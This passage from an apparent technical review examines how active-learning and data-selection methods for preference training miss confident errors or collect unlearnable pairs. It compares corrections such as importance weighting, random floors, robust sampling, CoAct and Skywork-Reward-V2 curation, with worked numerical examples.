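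Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search. They took the examples that a trained classifier had assigned to one class with confidence above 0.65 and grouped them by features and confidence. A bandit algorithm then decided which group to sample next, balancing trying new groups against returning to productive ones. It could request labels for 20 percent of the examples.

They tested this on 25,000 images of cats and dogs, with a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The algorithm sampled groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs more often than a group of white cats, which contained few confident errors. It kept sampling the chihuahuas until none were left. Over the whole search, it came closer to the best possible result than random sampling, querying the least confident of these examples, or querying those least like the training data.

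The method works only if the errors cluster and the available features can separate them from correct predictions. The errors clustered in this test because the experimenters had left whole groups of dogs out of the training data. The confidence threshold is also low. A preference pair on which the model gives the wrong response a probability of 0.65 has a margin of only −0.6, so some of these errors are much milder than those with p near 0.

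Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combine the two approaches. They show workers a rule and ask them to invent examples that contradict it. A bandit algorithm picks which rule to show next. On three datasets, their method found confident errors more efficiently than the earlier methods they compared it with.

### Uncertainty far from the training data

A committee of models should do better than a single model, because its members may disagree about unfamiliar examples. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on predicting the properties of materials in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*. They trained neural networks on a database with every fluorine-containing compound removed, and measured uncertainty by the spread of five networks' predictions. In a second experiment, they removed iron instead.

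The five networks predicted a compound's formation energy with an average error of about 0.04 electronvolts per atom on familiar materials. The error was 0.06 on iron compounds but 1.09 on fluorine compounds, about 30 times the error on familiar materials. The networks' predictions for fluorine compounds were also too close together, so the error bars often failed to reach the true value, much as the members of a committee of classifiers can all make the same confident error.

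Dale and colleagues then added fluorine compounds to the training data, starting with those on which the networks disagreed most. Random selection did as well or better until they had added about 20 percent of the available compounds. When they instead measured uncertainty using many small variations of one trained network, random selection did as well or better until about 50 percent. For iron, the choice of method made little difference. Two kinds of decision-tree model gave broadly similar results, so the problem is not specific to neural networks.

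They also tried to correct the uncertainties by calibration, which adjusts them to match the errors on familiar test data. This rarely helped on fluorine. One of the two calibration methods multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor, which can't change the order in which active learning selects compounds. Similarly, if a developer divides all of a preference model's margins by a constant to make p better calibrated, the same pairs still have the smallest margins, even if the probabilities are more accurate.

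The experiment is weaker evidence that active learning neglects whole regions, because every candidate in the pool contained fluorine, so the method could only choose the wrong fluorine compounds, not pass over fluorine altogether. The networks were less certain about fluorine compounds than about familiar materials, though the difference was too small, so the method might well have favoured fluorine compounds in a mixed pool. Dale and colleagues blame poor uncertainty estimates for the failure, but the "might" in their title is appropriate, because they didn't check whether ranking the compounds by their true errors would beat random selection.

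### Examples the model cannot learn

A method can also fail by choosing too many bad examples. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods with five models that answer questions about images. The methods included BALD, which measures disagreement, and one that selects for diversity. On four datasets, with pools of up to 900,000 examples, none reliably beat random selection, whether the model started with 5 or 50 percent of the pool labelled.

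To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded how much probability a model gave to the correct answer for each example during training, and how much that probability varied. Some groups of examples stayed low on both measures, so the model never learned them. Many were questions that required outside knowledge ("What does the symbol on the blanket mean?"), reading text in the image, or guessing what the questioner meant ("What is on the shelf?"). They call these groups collective outliers, and found that active learning selected more of them than random selection did.

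They then removed the outliers from the pool in stages, and active learning became more efficient as more were removed. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure. However, identifying the outliers required labels for the whole pool, which a developer still deciding what to label doesn't have.

Outliers among preference pairs would look different. One of the image datasets has more than 3,000 possible answers, so a model can give the correct one a probability of 0.01 and still be highly uncertain, with the rest spread over many others. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so a model that gives the correct one 0.01 gives the wrong one 0.99, and uncertainty sampling will skip the pair.

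An uncertainty-based method would waste its labelling budget on pairs that stay near p = 0.5 however long the model trains. Annotators may be evenly split on these pairs, or the better response may depend on a fact the model doesn't know, such as which of two dates for an obscure battle is right. Unlearnable pairs that stay near p = 0 become a problem only after labelling, when a method that favours high loss will select them. Some of Gao and colleagues' hardest pairs are of this kind.

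### Wrong labels on hard examples

Examples that are hard for the model may also be hard for annotators. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, separates two ways this could harm uncertainty sampling. The method may collect more wrong labels than random selection, or wrong labels may do more damage near the decision boundary.

Uy trained logistic regressions on three small tabular datasets, with 100 repetitions each, and compared uncertainty sampling with random selection as the number of labels grew from 20 to 120. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved accuracy by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points over that range. Uy then reversed up to 30 percent of the labels in the pool, either at random or with a higher probability for difficult examples. A separate model rated difficulty, so the ratings did not depend on the classifier's confidence.

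On a breast cancer dataset, label errors concentrated on difficult examples reduced the benefit of uncertainty sampling by about one point more than random label errors did, at six of the eight error rates. On the other two datasets, there was no clear difference between the two kinds of error. Even with 30 percent of the labels wrong, uncertainty sampling still did better than random selection on average.

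To separate the two effects, Uy ran uncertainty sampling again with errors placed at random, keeping the share of wrong labels the same as before. If errors on difficult examples were especially damaging, the matched runs should have been more accurate. They were not, and on one dataset they were significantly less accurate at two of the error rates. When annotator mistakes do hurt a method, the number of wrong labels it collects seems to matter more than which examples are mislabeled, at least for a small linear model.

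One of Uy's side results bears more directly on confident errors. The third dataset, MAGIC, contains telescope recordings of gamma rays and of background events. After 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling gave an accuracy 1.1 points higher than random selection. But when Uy set the threshold to let through at most 1 percent of background events, the model detected 3.2 points fewer gamma rays than with random selection. Only 13 of the 1,338 background events in the test set can pass under that limit, so the result depends heavily on the ones the model most confidently mistakes for gamma rays. Labels near the boundary improved the boundary but worsened the ranking further away from it. With a 10 percent limit, the loss grew to 9.2 points, so it was not confined to the most extreme mistakes.

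### Weighing the two failures for preference pairs

A method can neglect confident errors and collect too many bad examples at the same time. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 pairs. The model is confidently wrong about 500 of them, unsure about another 500, and confidently right about the rest. Of the 500 it is unsure about, it can learn from only 200. With a budget of 500 labels, the two methods would select roughly the following:

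| Pairs selected | Uncertainty sampling | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 0 | 25 |
| Unsure, learnable | 200 | 10 |
| Unsure, unlearnable | 300 | 15 |
| Confidently right | 0 | 450 |

Uncertainty sampling yields 200 useful labels and random selection yields 35, so uncertainty sampling could easily produce the better average while leaving every confident error in place. If the model could learn from only 20 of the unsure pairs, uncertainty sampling would yield 20 useful labels and random selection 26. Random selection would then produce the better average and be the only method to reach the confident errors.

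Evidence of accuracy loss compared with random selection is stronger for collecting bad examples than for missing regions. Karamcheti and colleagues found bad examples being collected in large, natural datasets and reduced the problem by changing the pool. Most demonstrations of missed regions use constructed data or a deliberately poor starting set. But average accuracy can hide a missed region, so the lack of large measured losses is weak evidence that such misses are rare.

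Tomanek and colleagues' classifier had no information about people's names at first, whereas a pretrained language model has already been trained on text of almost every kind. DPO also begins with p = 0.5 for every pair, so no region is confidently wrong in the first round. False confidence can develop only as the model generalises from the first labelled pairs, which therefore serve as the starting set. If those pairs come mostly from specialists who like jargon, the model may become confident about jargon everywhere, and uncertainty sampling would then stop selecting pairs that contain it. A separate reward model that has already been trained on other preferences doesn't have this neutral start.

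Pretraining does not fully protect against such failures, however. One of the models Karamcheti and colleagues tested had been pretrained on images and text, yet it performed worse with active learning than with random selection on a small dataset of questions about sports.

A language model also uses the same parameters for every kind of text, so labels from one region can change its predictions in another. In Tomanek and colleagues' experiment, the missed class was found only when the classifier became uncertain about its members. Such chance discoveries should happen more often in a language model, because training on other regions keeps shifting its margins. But these shifts may equally make the model more confident in an error.

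Long responses should help in the same way that whole sentences did. A developer may select a pair because the model is unsure which response is more accurate, and the two may also differ in jargon. But in Tomanek and colleagues' task, every word in the sentence received its own label, whereas a preference pair gets a single label for all the differences between its responses. If the annotator chooses a response because it is more accurate, the label also counts for or against jargon, depending on which response contains more of it. It therefore takes many pairs to show how annotators view jargon itself.

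In most of the older experiments the pool was fixed, so a document that a method overlooked was still available in later rounds. When a model writes its own responses, each round adds new pairs, so a neglected region may be sampled later. But the model's errors also change the pool. As training makes jargon more common in the model's answers, fewer pairs include a plain alternative for the annotator to choose, and random selection from the same pool can't replace the missing pairs.

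## Importance weighting, random sampling and other corrections

If the pool still contains the pairs that a selection method neglects, a developer can keep the method and give more weight in training to the few neglected pairs it selects. Alternatively, the developer can change the method to select more of them.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

Importance weighting gives each selected pair a weight equal to the number of pool pairs it represents. A pair with a 1 in 10 chance of selection gets a weight of 10, and one with a 1 in 500 chance gets a weight of 500.

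Let the pool hold N pairs. Pair i has loss ℓᵢ and selection probability sᵢ, and Qᵢ is 1 if the method selects it and 0 otherwise. The weighted training loss is

(1/N) Σ (Qᵢ / sᵢ) ℓᵢ

where the sum runs over the whole pool. Qᵢ equals 1 with probability sᵢ, so over many repetitions Qᵢ/sᵢ averages sᵢ · (1/sᵢ) = 1, and the weighted loss averages to the loss on the full pool. The same holds for the gradient.

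This argument fails for any pair whose selection probability sᵢ is 0, because that pair's term is missing from every repetition and no weight on the other pairs can restore it. Weighting therefore has no effect under top-k selection, in which the developer takes the k highest-scoring pairs, because the selected pairs have a probability of 1, and hence a weight of 1, while all the others have a probability of 0.

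Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, calculate that the estimate of average loss omits the total loss of the excluded pairs divided by N, the number of pairs in the pool. Suppose a method never selects the 500 pairs of a blind spot in a pool of 10,000, and the model gives each of them p = 0.02, a loss of 3.9. These pairs add 0.20 to the pool's average loss. If the other pairs have an average loss of 0.2, the pool's true average loss is 0.39, but the developer's estimate is 0.19.

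Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to give every pair a chance of being selected. The developer can draw pairs with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a constant called the temperature. Under expected gradient length, a toss-up (p = 0.5) scores 0.5 and a pair at p = 0.02 scores 0.039. The toss-up is about 100 times as likely to be drawn at T = 0.1, but only 1.6 times as likely at T = 1. Alternatively, the developer can pick a pair uniformly at random with some small probability and otherwise take the pair with the top score.

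They also handle a complication that arises when the developer builds a batch one pair at a time. Later draws can't return to pairs already chosen, so dividing by each draw's probability no longer gives an unbiased loss. For a batch of M pairs, in which draw number m had probability q of landing on the pair it chose, their weight for that pair is

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [ 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ]

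With uniform draws, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Every weight is also 1 when the developer labels the entire pool.

Importance weighting is mainly useful when developers select pairs before labelling them. Rules such as LossDiff-IRM drop pairs that are already labelled, because the developer wants a training loss that differs from the full pool's. Weights that restored the full pool's loss would undo the selection.

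### One pair standing for five hundred

Suppose again that 500 of 10,000 pairs lie in a blind spot. The method selects each of these with probability 0.002 and every other pair with probability 0.105, so it selects about 1,000 pairs in total. The developer can expect one of them to be a blind-spot pair, which would have a weight of 500, while each of the others would have a weight of 9.5.

The third column of the table estimates how many blind-spot pairs the pool contains by adding up the weights of the selected ones. The effective sample size is the squared total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, and is roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative as the weighted sample.

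| Blind-spot pairs selected | Chance | Estimated number in the pool | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 500 | 294 |
| 2 | 18% | 1,000 | 187 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1,500 or more | 144 or less |

The estimates average out to the correct 500, but a developer trains on only one selection. The blind spot is missing from more than a third of selections. In the rest, including it removes most of the effective sample.

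Relying on a single pair is also risky. If its label is wrong, the developer puts 5 percent of the total weight on a mistake. Even if the label is right, the pair's weighted gradient is about 100 times as long as a toss-up's, assuming ∇m has the same length for both. Many developers clip very long gradients to keep training stable, and clipping would remove most of the correction.

If the developer draws 200 of the 1,000 pairs uniformly and uses the selection scores to choose the other 800, the uniform draws alone include about 10 blind-spot pairs, and the chance of getting none falls to about 1 in 30,000. Each blind-spot pair now has a selection probability of about 0.022 and a weight of about 46, and the effective sample size is about 870. The standard deviation of the blind spot's estimated contribution to the loss falls from 0.20, as large as the contribution itself, to 0.06.

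This random floor uses 200 labels that could have gone to higher-scoring pairs, but it also gives the developer an unbiased check on the model. If 3 percent of labels are wrong, the 200 pairs should contain about ten real confident errors and up to six label errors that look the same. A second annotator can review all of them in an afternoon.

A floor of this size does little for very small regions. If a region makes up 0.1 percent of the pool, 200 uniform draws have an 82 percent chance of missing it. The developer would need about 3,000 draws for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one pair from the region.

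### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a complete learning method around these weights. Unlabelled examples arrive one at a time. For each one, the method computes a query probability from the example and the labels so far, then decides at random, with that probability, whether to request a label. Each labelled example enters the training set weighted by the inverse of its query probability, and the method picks the model with the lowest weighted loss. Because the developer sets the probabilities, the size of the bias is known exactly. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) names this as the advantage over other active learning methods.

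Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best model available, provided that no query probability falls below some positive minimum, s. In the worst case, it needs 2/s² times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is 200 times as many when s is 0.1 and 500,000 times as many when s is 0.002. The number needed in practice should be far lower, but the guarantee quickly loses its value as s shrinks.

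Their second rule bases the query probability on disagreement between models. The developer keeps every model whose weighted loss is close to the lowest, and sets the probability to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new example, under either label. A pair about which the current model is certain can then get a high probability, as long as another model fits the labels almost as well and ranks the other response higher. In Dasgupta's example of four groups on a line, thresholds on both sides of the overlooked group would be kept until labels from that group showed which were better. This rule needs no fixed minimum probability, because if all the kept models have the same loss on an example, its label can't help to choose among them.

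For the logistic loss, which DPO uses, their bound on the number of labels contains a further factor of up to 1 + eᴮ, where B is the largest margin. This upper limit is about 2.8 when B is 0.6 and about 56 when B is 4, so this guarantee is also weakest where the model is confident.

The experiments were small. In one, a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s used less than a third of the labels and had about the same test loss as one trained on all of them. In another, disagreement among ten decision trees determined the probability of requesting each label, with a minimum of 0.1. On five standard datasets, this method requested 40 to 82 percent of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 points lower to 0.8 points higher than with all the labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not compare it with training on an equal number of random labels, so the savings can't confidently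 be credited to the selection or the weights.

Nobody can enumerate all the language models that fit a set of preference labels, so a developer would have to use a small committee of them. If its members shared a mistake, the developer would depend on the minimum selection probability to pick examples that reveal it. A fixed pool makes the design easier because the developer can set the probabilities after looking at all the candidates, as *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) does. This is impossible when candidates arrive in a stream. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives new bounds for the streaming version.

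### Why the weights can fade

Even when selection keeps the right pairs, the weights may have little lasting effect on a large model. The usual reference for this is Byrd and Lipton's *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites.

A simple calculation shows how it can happen. Take a model with so many parameters that it can adjust each pair's margin separately. Under small gradient steps, a pair with importance weight w gains margin at the rate wa(1 − p), where a = ‖∇m‖². Since 1 − p = 1/(1 + eᵐ), the margin after training time t satisfies

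m + eᵐ = wat + constant

The weight only rescales time, so a pair with a weight of 500 gets from m = −4 to m = 0 about 53 times as fast as a pair with a weight of 9.5. Later, the difference between their margins settles at log(500/9.5), or about 4, while both margins keep growing. When the lighter pair reaches a margin of 6, the heavier one is near 10, and the model orders both correctly with near certainty.

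Weights have a permanent effect when the model can't fit every pair. Suppose a model has only one parameter for jargon, θ. The margin is θ on specialists' pairs, for which jargon is better, and −θ on laypeople's pairs. The weighted loss is lowest when σ(θ) equals the specialists' share of the total weight. Suppose also that the 500 blind-spot pairs are the laypeople's. If only one of them is among 1,000 selected pairs and there are no weights, θ is 6.9 and the model gives the laypeople's labels a probability of 0.001. Importance weights restore the true shares of 95 and 5 percent, which lowers θ to 2.9 and raises that probability to 0.05. The error is less extreme, but the model is still confidently wrong, as it would be after training on the full pool.

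Farquhar and colleagues found a similar division. Removing the bias of active learning helped most in models such as linear regression, where each example affects predictions everywhere. In neural networks, where an example mostly affects predictions for nearby inputs, the correction could be useless or harmful during training. They attribute this to a regularising effect of the bias, which can help a model generalise when it has many parameters and little data. However, better overall generalisation does not justify leaving a known blind spot uncorrected.

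Importance weights probably have some effect in preference training. Large models can eventually fit almost any preference dataset, but if a developer stops training after one or two passes, the weights still influence which errors the model has corrected.

### Background queries

A minimum share of random samples does not need importance weights to be useful. *Active learning using region-based sampling* (Dasgupta and Freund, 2023) makes random sampling a permanent part of its method. The method places each point in overlapping neighbourhoods of different sizes and uses labels from randomly sampled points to find which of two labels is more common in each neighbourhood. If a point lies in one neighbourhood with mostly positive labels and another with mostly negative ones, the method requests more labels there.

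Checking the majority label in smaller neighbourhoods avoids one way of wasting labels. When a neighbourhood's labels are evenly split, they may be close to coin flips throughout, so more queries achieve little. Alternatively, the neighbourhood may contain a positive part next to a negative part, which more queries will separate. An ordinary uncertainty score can be the same in both cases, but smaller neighbourhoods will show clear and opposite majorities only in the second.

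For every focused query, the method makes one background query, drawn uniformly from the whole pool. Dasgupta and Freund include background queries because the correct label can change within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, so an inferred label is never certain. Of 1,000 labels, 500 would come from background queries, and about 25 of those would fall in the blind spot from the worked example. The method can therefore need twice as many labels as one that makes only the focused queries, but no sizeable region stays unlabelled for long.

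The guarantees don't require labels to vary smoothly from one point to the next. In simple one-dimensional cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. But the constants are large. Under the formula, a developer needs about 8,700 labels per neighbourhood to detect a split of 75 to 25 or stronger in any of 1,000 neighbourhoods, with a 5 percent chance of a mistake. Overlapping neighbourhoods can share labels.

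With preference pairs, the label could be whether the annotator agreed with the model, which means the same thing throughout a neighbourhood. A neighbourhood where annotators mostly reject the model's confident predictions would then be a blind spot by definition.

### Moving towards uniform sampling

A fixed floor spends the same share of the budget on random pairs whether the model's confidence is reliable or not. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, adjust the share to the evidence. Their aim is to estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of voters who approve of a candidate, from a model's predictions and a limited number of true labels. With f for the prediction, Y for the true label and Q and s as before, the estimate is the average of

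f + (Q/s)(Y − f)

The variance of the importance-weighted estimate depends on the average of (Y − f)²(1/s − 1), where Y is the label, f is the model's prediction and s is the item's probability of selection. This term is largest when the model makes a big error on an item that had little chance of selection. Sampling by uncertainty gives every confident error a low chance of selection.

The best selection probability is proportional to the model's typical error, measured as the square root of its average squared error. The typical error is 0.5 for a toss-up and 0.62 for a pair on which the model gives one response a probability of 0.98 but annotators reject that response 40 percent of the time. Compared with toss-ups, an ideal rule would therefore sample this part of the blind spot slightly more often, whereas a rule that relies on the model's own probabilities samples it 1/25 as often.

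Li and colleagues do not know the true errors either, so they first label a batch and use it to estimate them. They then consider rules between the uncertainty-based one and the uniform one, and recommend a geometric range. The rule at position ρ multiplies the uncertainty-based probability raised to the power 1 − ρ by the uniform probability raised to the power ρ, then rescales the result to fit the budget. At ρ = 0.5, the worked example would yield about 7 blind-spot pairs, compared with about 25 for a simple average of the two rules.

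The method picks the ρ with the lowest estimated variance. The error estimates may also be poor, so a further step picks the ρ that does best when those estimates are wrong by up to a set amount. This pushes the rule towards uniform sampling. Li and colleagues prove that the variance is no higher than under either original rule, provided there is enough data and the error estimates become accurate.

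One experiment used a survey on the 2020 United States presidential election, with a prediction model trained on little data to make its uncertainties unreliable. Sampling by uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling, and the robust method did better than both. Other experiments estimated the relationship between age and income in census data, and used GPT-4o's predictions and stated confidence in three text-annotation tasks. In the text tasks, sampling by confidence often gave very wide error bars, because overconfident answers had tiny selection probabilities. The robust method was essentially never worse than either alternative.

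None of these experiments trained a model on the selected labels, and none used preference pairs. A developer could still use the method unchanged to estimate how often, across the pool, annotators reject the response the model ranks higher. The weak point would be the initial batch, which can miss a small region, as a random target set can. The error estimates for that region would then be based on data from other regions.

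### Confident answers far from verified ones

A more direct approach looks for confident errors using a signal other than confidence. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics and physics problems. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and its consistency is the share that reach the most common final answer. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred response of a pair, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response.

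In each round, CoAct sends 300 of these pairs to GPT-5, which judges them with access to the correct answers. Half are the pairs with the lowest consistency. The other half come from problems on which at least four or five of the eight solutions agree, and CoAct picks those whose internal representations in the model lie farthest from any problem on which an earlier round confirmed the model's preference. It trains the model on the remaining consistent pairs, using the model's own labels, and on similar pairs for new problems that the model writes itself.

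Selecting distant pairs worked well for finding the model's errors. In the fourth round with Llama3-8B, the model's preference was wrong on 83 percent of these pairs for GSM8K, 87 percent for MATH and 84 percent for the physics problems of WebInstruct. The rate was 70 to 74 percent for the least consistent pairs from the same group, and much lower for random picks. Xu and colleagues also report that GPT-5 disagreed with only 10 to 19 percent of the constructed preference labels in that round, so selecting by distance raised the error rate several times over.

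Agreement among four of eight solutions doesn't require much confidence, and it measures confidence in an answer, whereas the margin measures confidence in a comparison. So many of these errors are probably milder than those with p near 0. The correction may also be imperfect. CoAct reverses the pair when the most common answer is wrong, but the least common answer is often wrong too, in which case the model learns to prefer one mistake to another.

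It is much less clear whether finding these errors improved the model, because no ablation removes this step by itself. Xu and colleagues removed only the self-labelled pairs and the newly written problems. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama3-8B after four rounds.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Highest entropy | 36.6 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
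| Smallest margin | 37.3 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| High entropy, then smallest margin | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| CoAct, GPT-5's labels only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| CoAct, complete | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

With GPT-5's labels alone, CoAct beat random selection on two benchmarks and lost on all three to the rule that combines entropy with small margins. Its advantage in the complete version therefore seems to come largely from the extra training data. The distant pairs may still have helped indirectly, since each one sent to GPT-5 probably had a wrong label that CoAct then avoided training on. Differences on WebInstruct are hard to interpret because its test set has only 156 problems.

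Xu and colleagues attribute the small-margin rule to Muldrew and colleagues, who query the largest margins. If the code follows the description, the comparison does not test Muldrew and colleagues' method. But it gives some support to querying small margins, which beat random selection on two of the three benchmarks.

A theorem in the paper supports mixing in the model's own labels. It shows that N self-labelled pairs, of which a fraction e are wrong, are as useful as N(1 − 2e)² correct ones, so 700 pairs with 10 percent errors are as useful as 448 correct pairs. But the theorem assumes that errors are random and that e is below one half. In a blind spot, the errors all point the same way and can outnumber the correct labels, so the theorem doesn't cover the pairs that CoAct's distance rule is meant to remove.

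### Retrieving pairs near known errors

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use known errors to find more errors. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and trained reward models on the 26 million left after two stages of curation. The first stage looks for the reward model's mistakes, and the second removes or reverses labels that other models reject.

In each of the first stage's eight rounds, they test the current reward model on pairs that people have carefully verified. For each verified pair, they retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool. They retrieve eight if the reward model gets the verified pair wrong, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if it gets the pair right with probability p, which is four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.98. Language models then judge the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts.

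The retrieval rule avoids the missing-label problem by computing the error on pairs with trusted labels and applying it to their neighbours. Each trusted pair brings in at least one new pair, even when the model is confidently right about it. But the rule can find a blind spot only if the trusted pairs include examples of it. Similarity depends on the prompt and on a description of what a good answer needs, not on the two responses, so the rule may be poor at finding errors of style, such as a preference for jargon.

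Liu and colleagues don't compare this retrieval with a random choice of pairs. In a one-round ablation, curation by language-model judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human curation by 2.3. Adding similar human-verified examples to the judges' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over the judges alone. That gain comes from better labels, so it isn't evidence for the error-driven search.

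The second stage needs no new human labels. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair keeps its original label if the gold model agrees with it and either the best model or the language-model judges do too. In an experimental version, Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and trained on them.

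People who checked a sample agreed with the two reward models on 86 percent of the labels they kept and 92 percent of those they reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71 and 60 percent, so the human-verified data evidently made the filter much better. But if 8 percent of the reversals were wrong across all 14 million discarded pairs, the filter would have reversed about 1.1 million correct labels. Some of these would be ordinary disagreements between people, but others would be mistakes that both reward models share, and training on the reversed labels would reinforce those mistakes.

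In an earlier run on 16 million pairs, the average score after eight rounds was 72.2 with the original labels. With human guidance, filtering gave 79.0 and adding reversed pairs gave 83.0. Without it, the scores were 74.2 and 74.5. Agreement between models therefore helped little until people had corrected the data that the models and judges relied on.

RM-Bench tests for blind spots about style by including hard comparisons in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. An earlier Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters got 49.3 percent of these right, and the new model of the same size and family got 86.5 percent. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the same curated data, got 54.8 percent, so the data alone did not remove the error. The result also doesn't show which stage was responsible for the improvement. Liu and colleagues warn that some discarded pairs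 are neither wrong nor useless, and they leave the study of those pairs to future work.

### What each correction requires

The table also includes two corrections from earlier: rescoring pairs during training and covering the blind spot in the target set. The last column lists only the tests described so far.

| Correction | What it needs | Cause it addresses | Tests on preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
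| Importance weighting | A known selection probability above zero for every pair | A region's share of the selected pairs is too small | None; Beygelzimer and colleagues used digits and tabular data |
| Random floor or background queries | Part of the labelling budget, and a pool that contains the region | Scores give the region almost no chance of selection | None as part of a mixed method; random selection alone is a common baseline |
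| Robust sampling | An initial batch of labels for estimating errors | The model's confidence is unreliable | None; Li and colleagues used surveys, a census and text annotation |
| Distance from verified answers | Reliable labels from earlier rounds | Confident errors look like confident successes | Yes, in CoAct, but without isolating the effect on accuracy |
| Retrieval near known errors | Verified pairs from the blind spot | Too few training pairs resemble the model's known errors | Yes, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, but without isolating the effect |
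| Filtering by agreement | Models trained on human-verified pairs | Label errors | Yes, with 86 percent human agreement on kept labels and 92 percent on reversed ones |
| Rescoring during training | Computing time for repeated scoring | Scores go out of date as the model learns | Yes, in SAGE, with a small benefit |
| Target-set coverage | Trusted examples from the blind spot | The target gradient opposes or ignores the correction | Yes, in Min and colleagues' tests on length and flattery |
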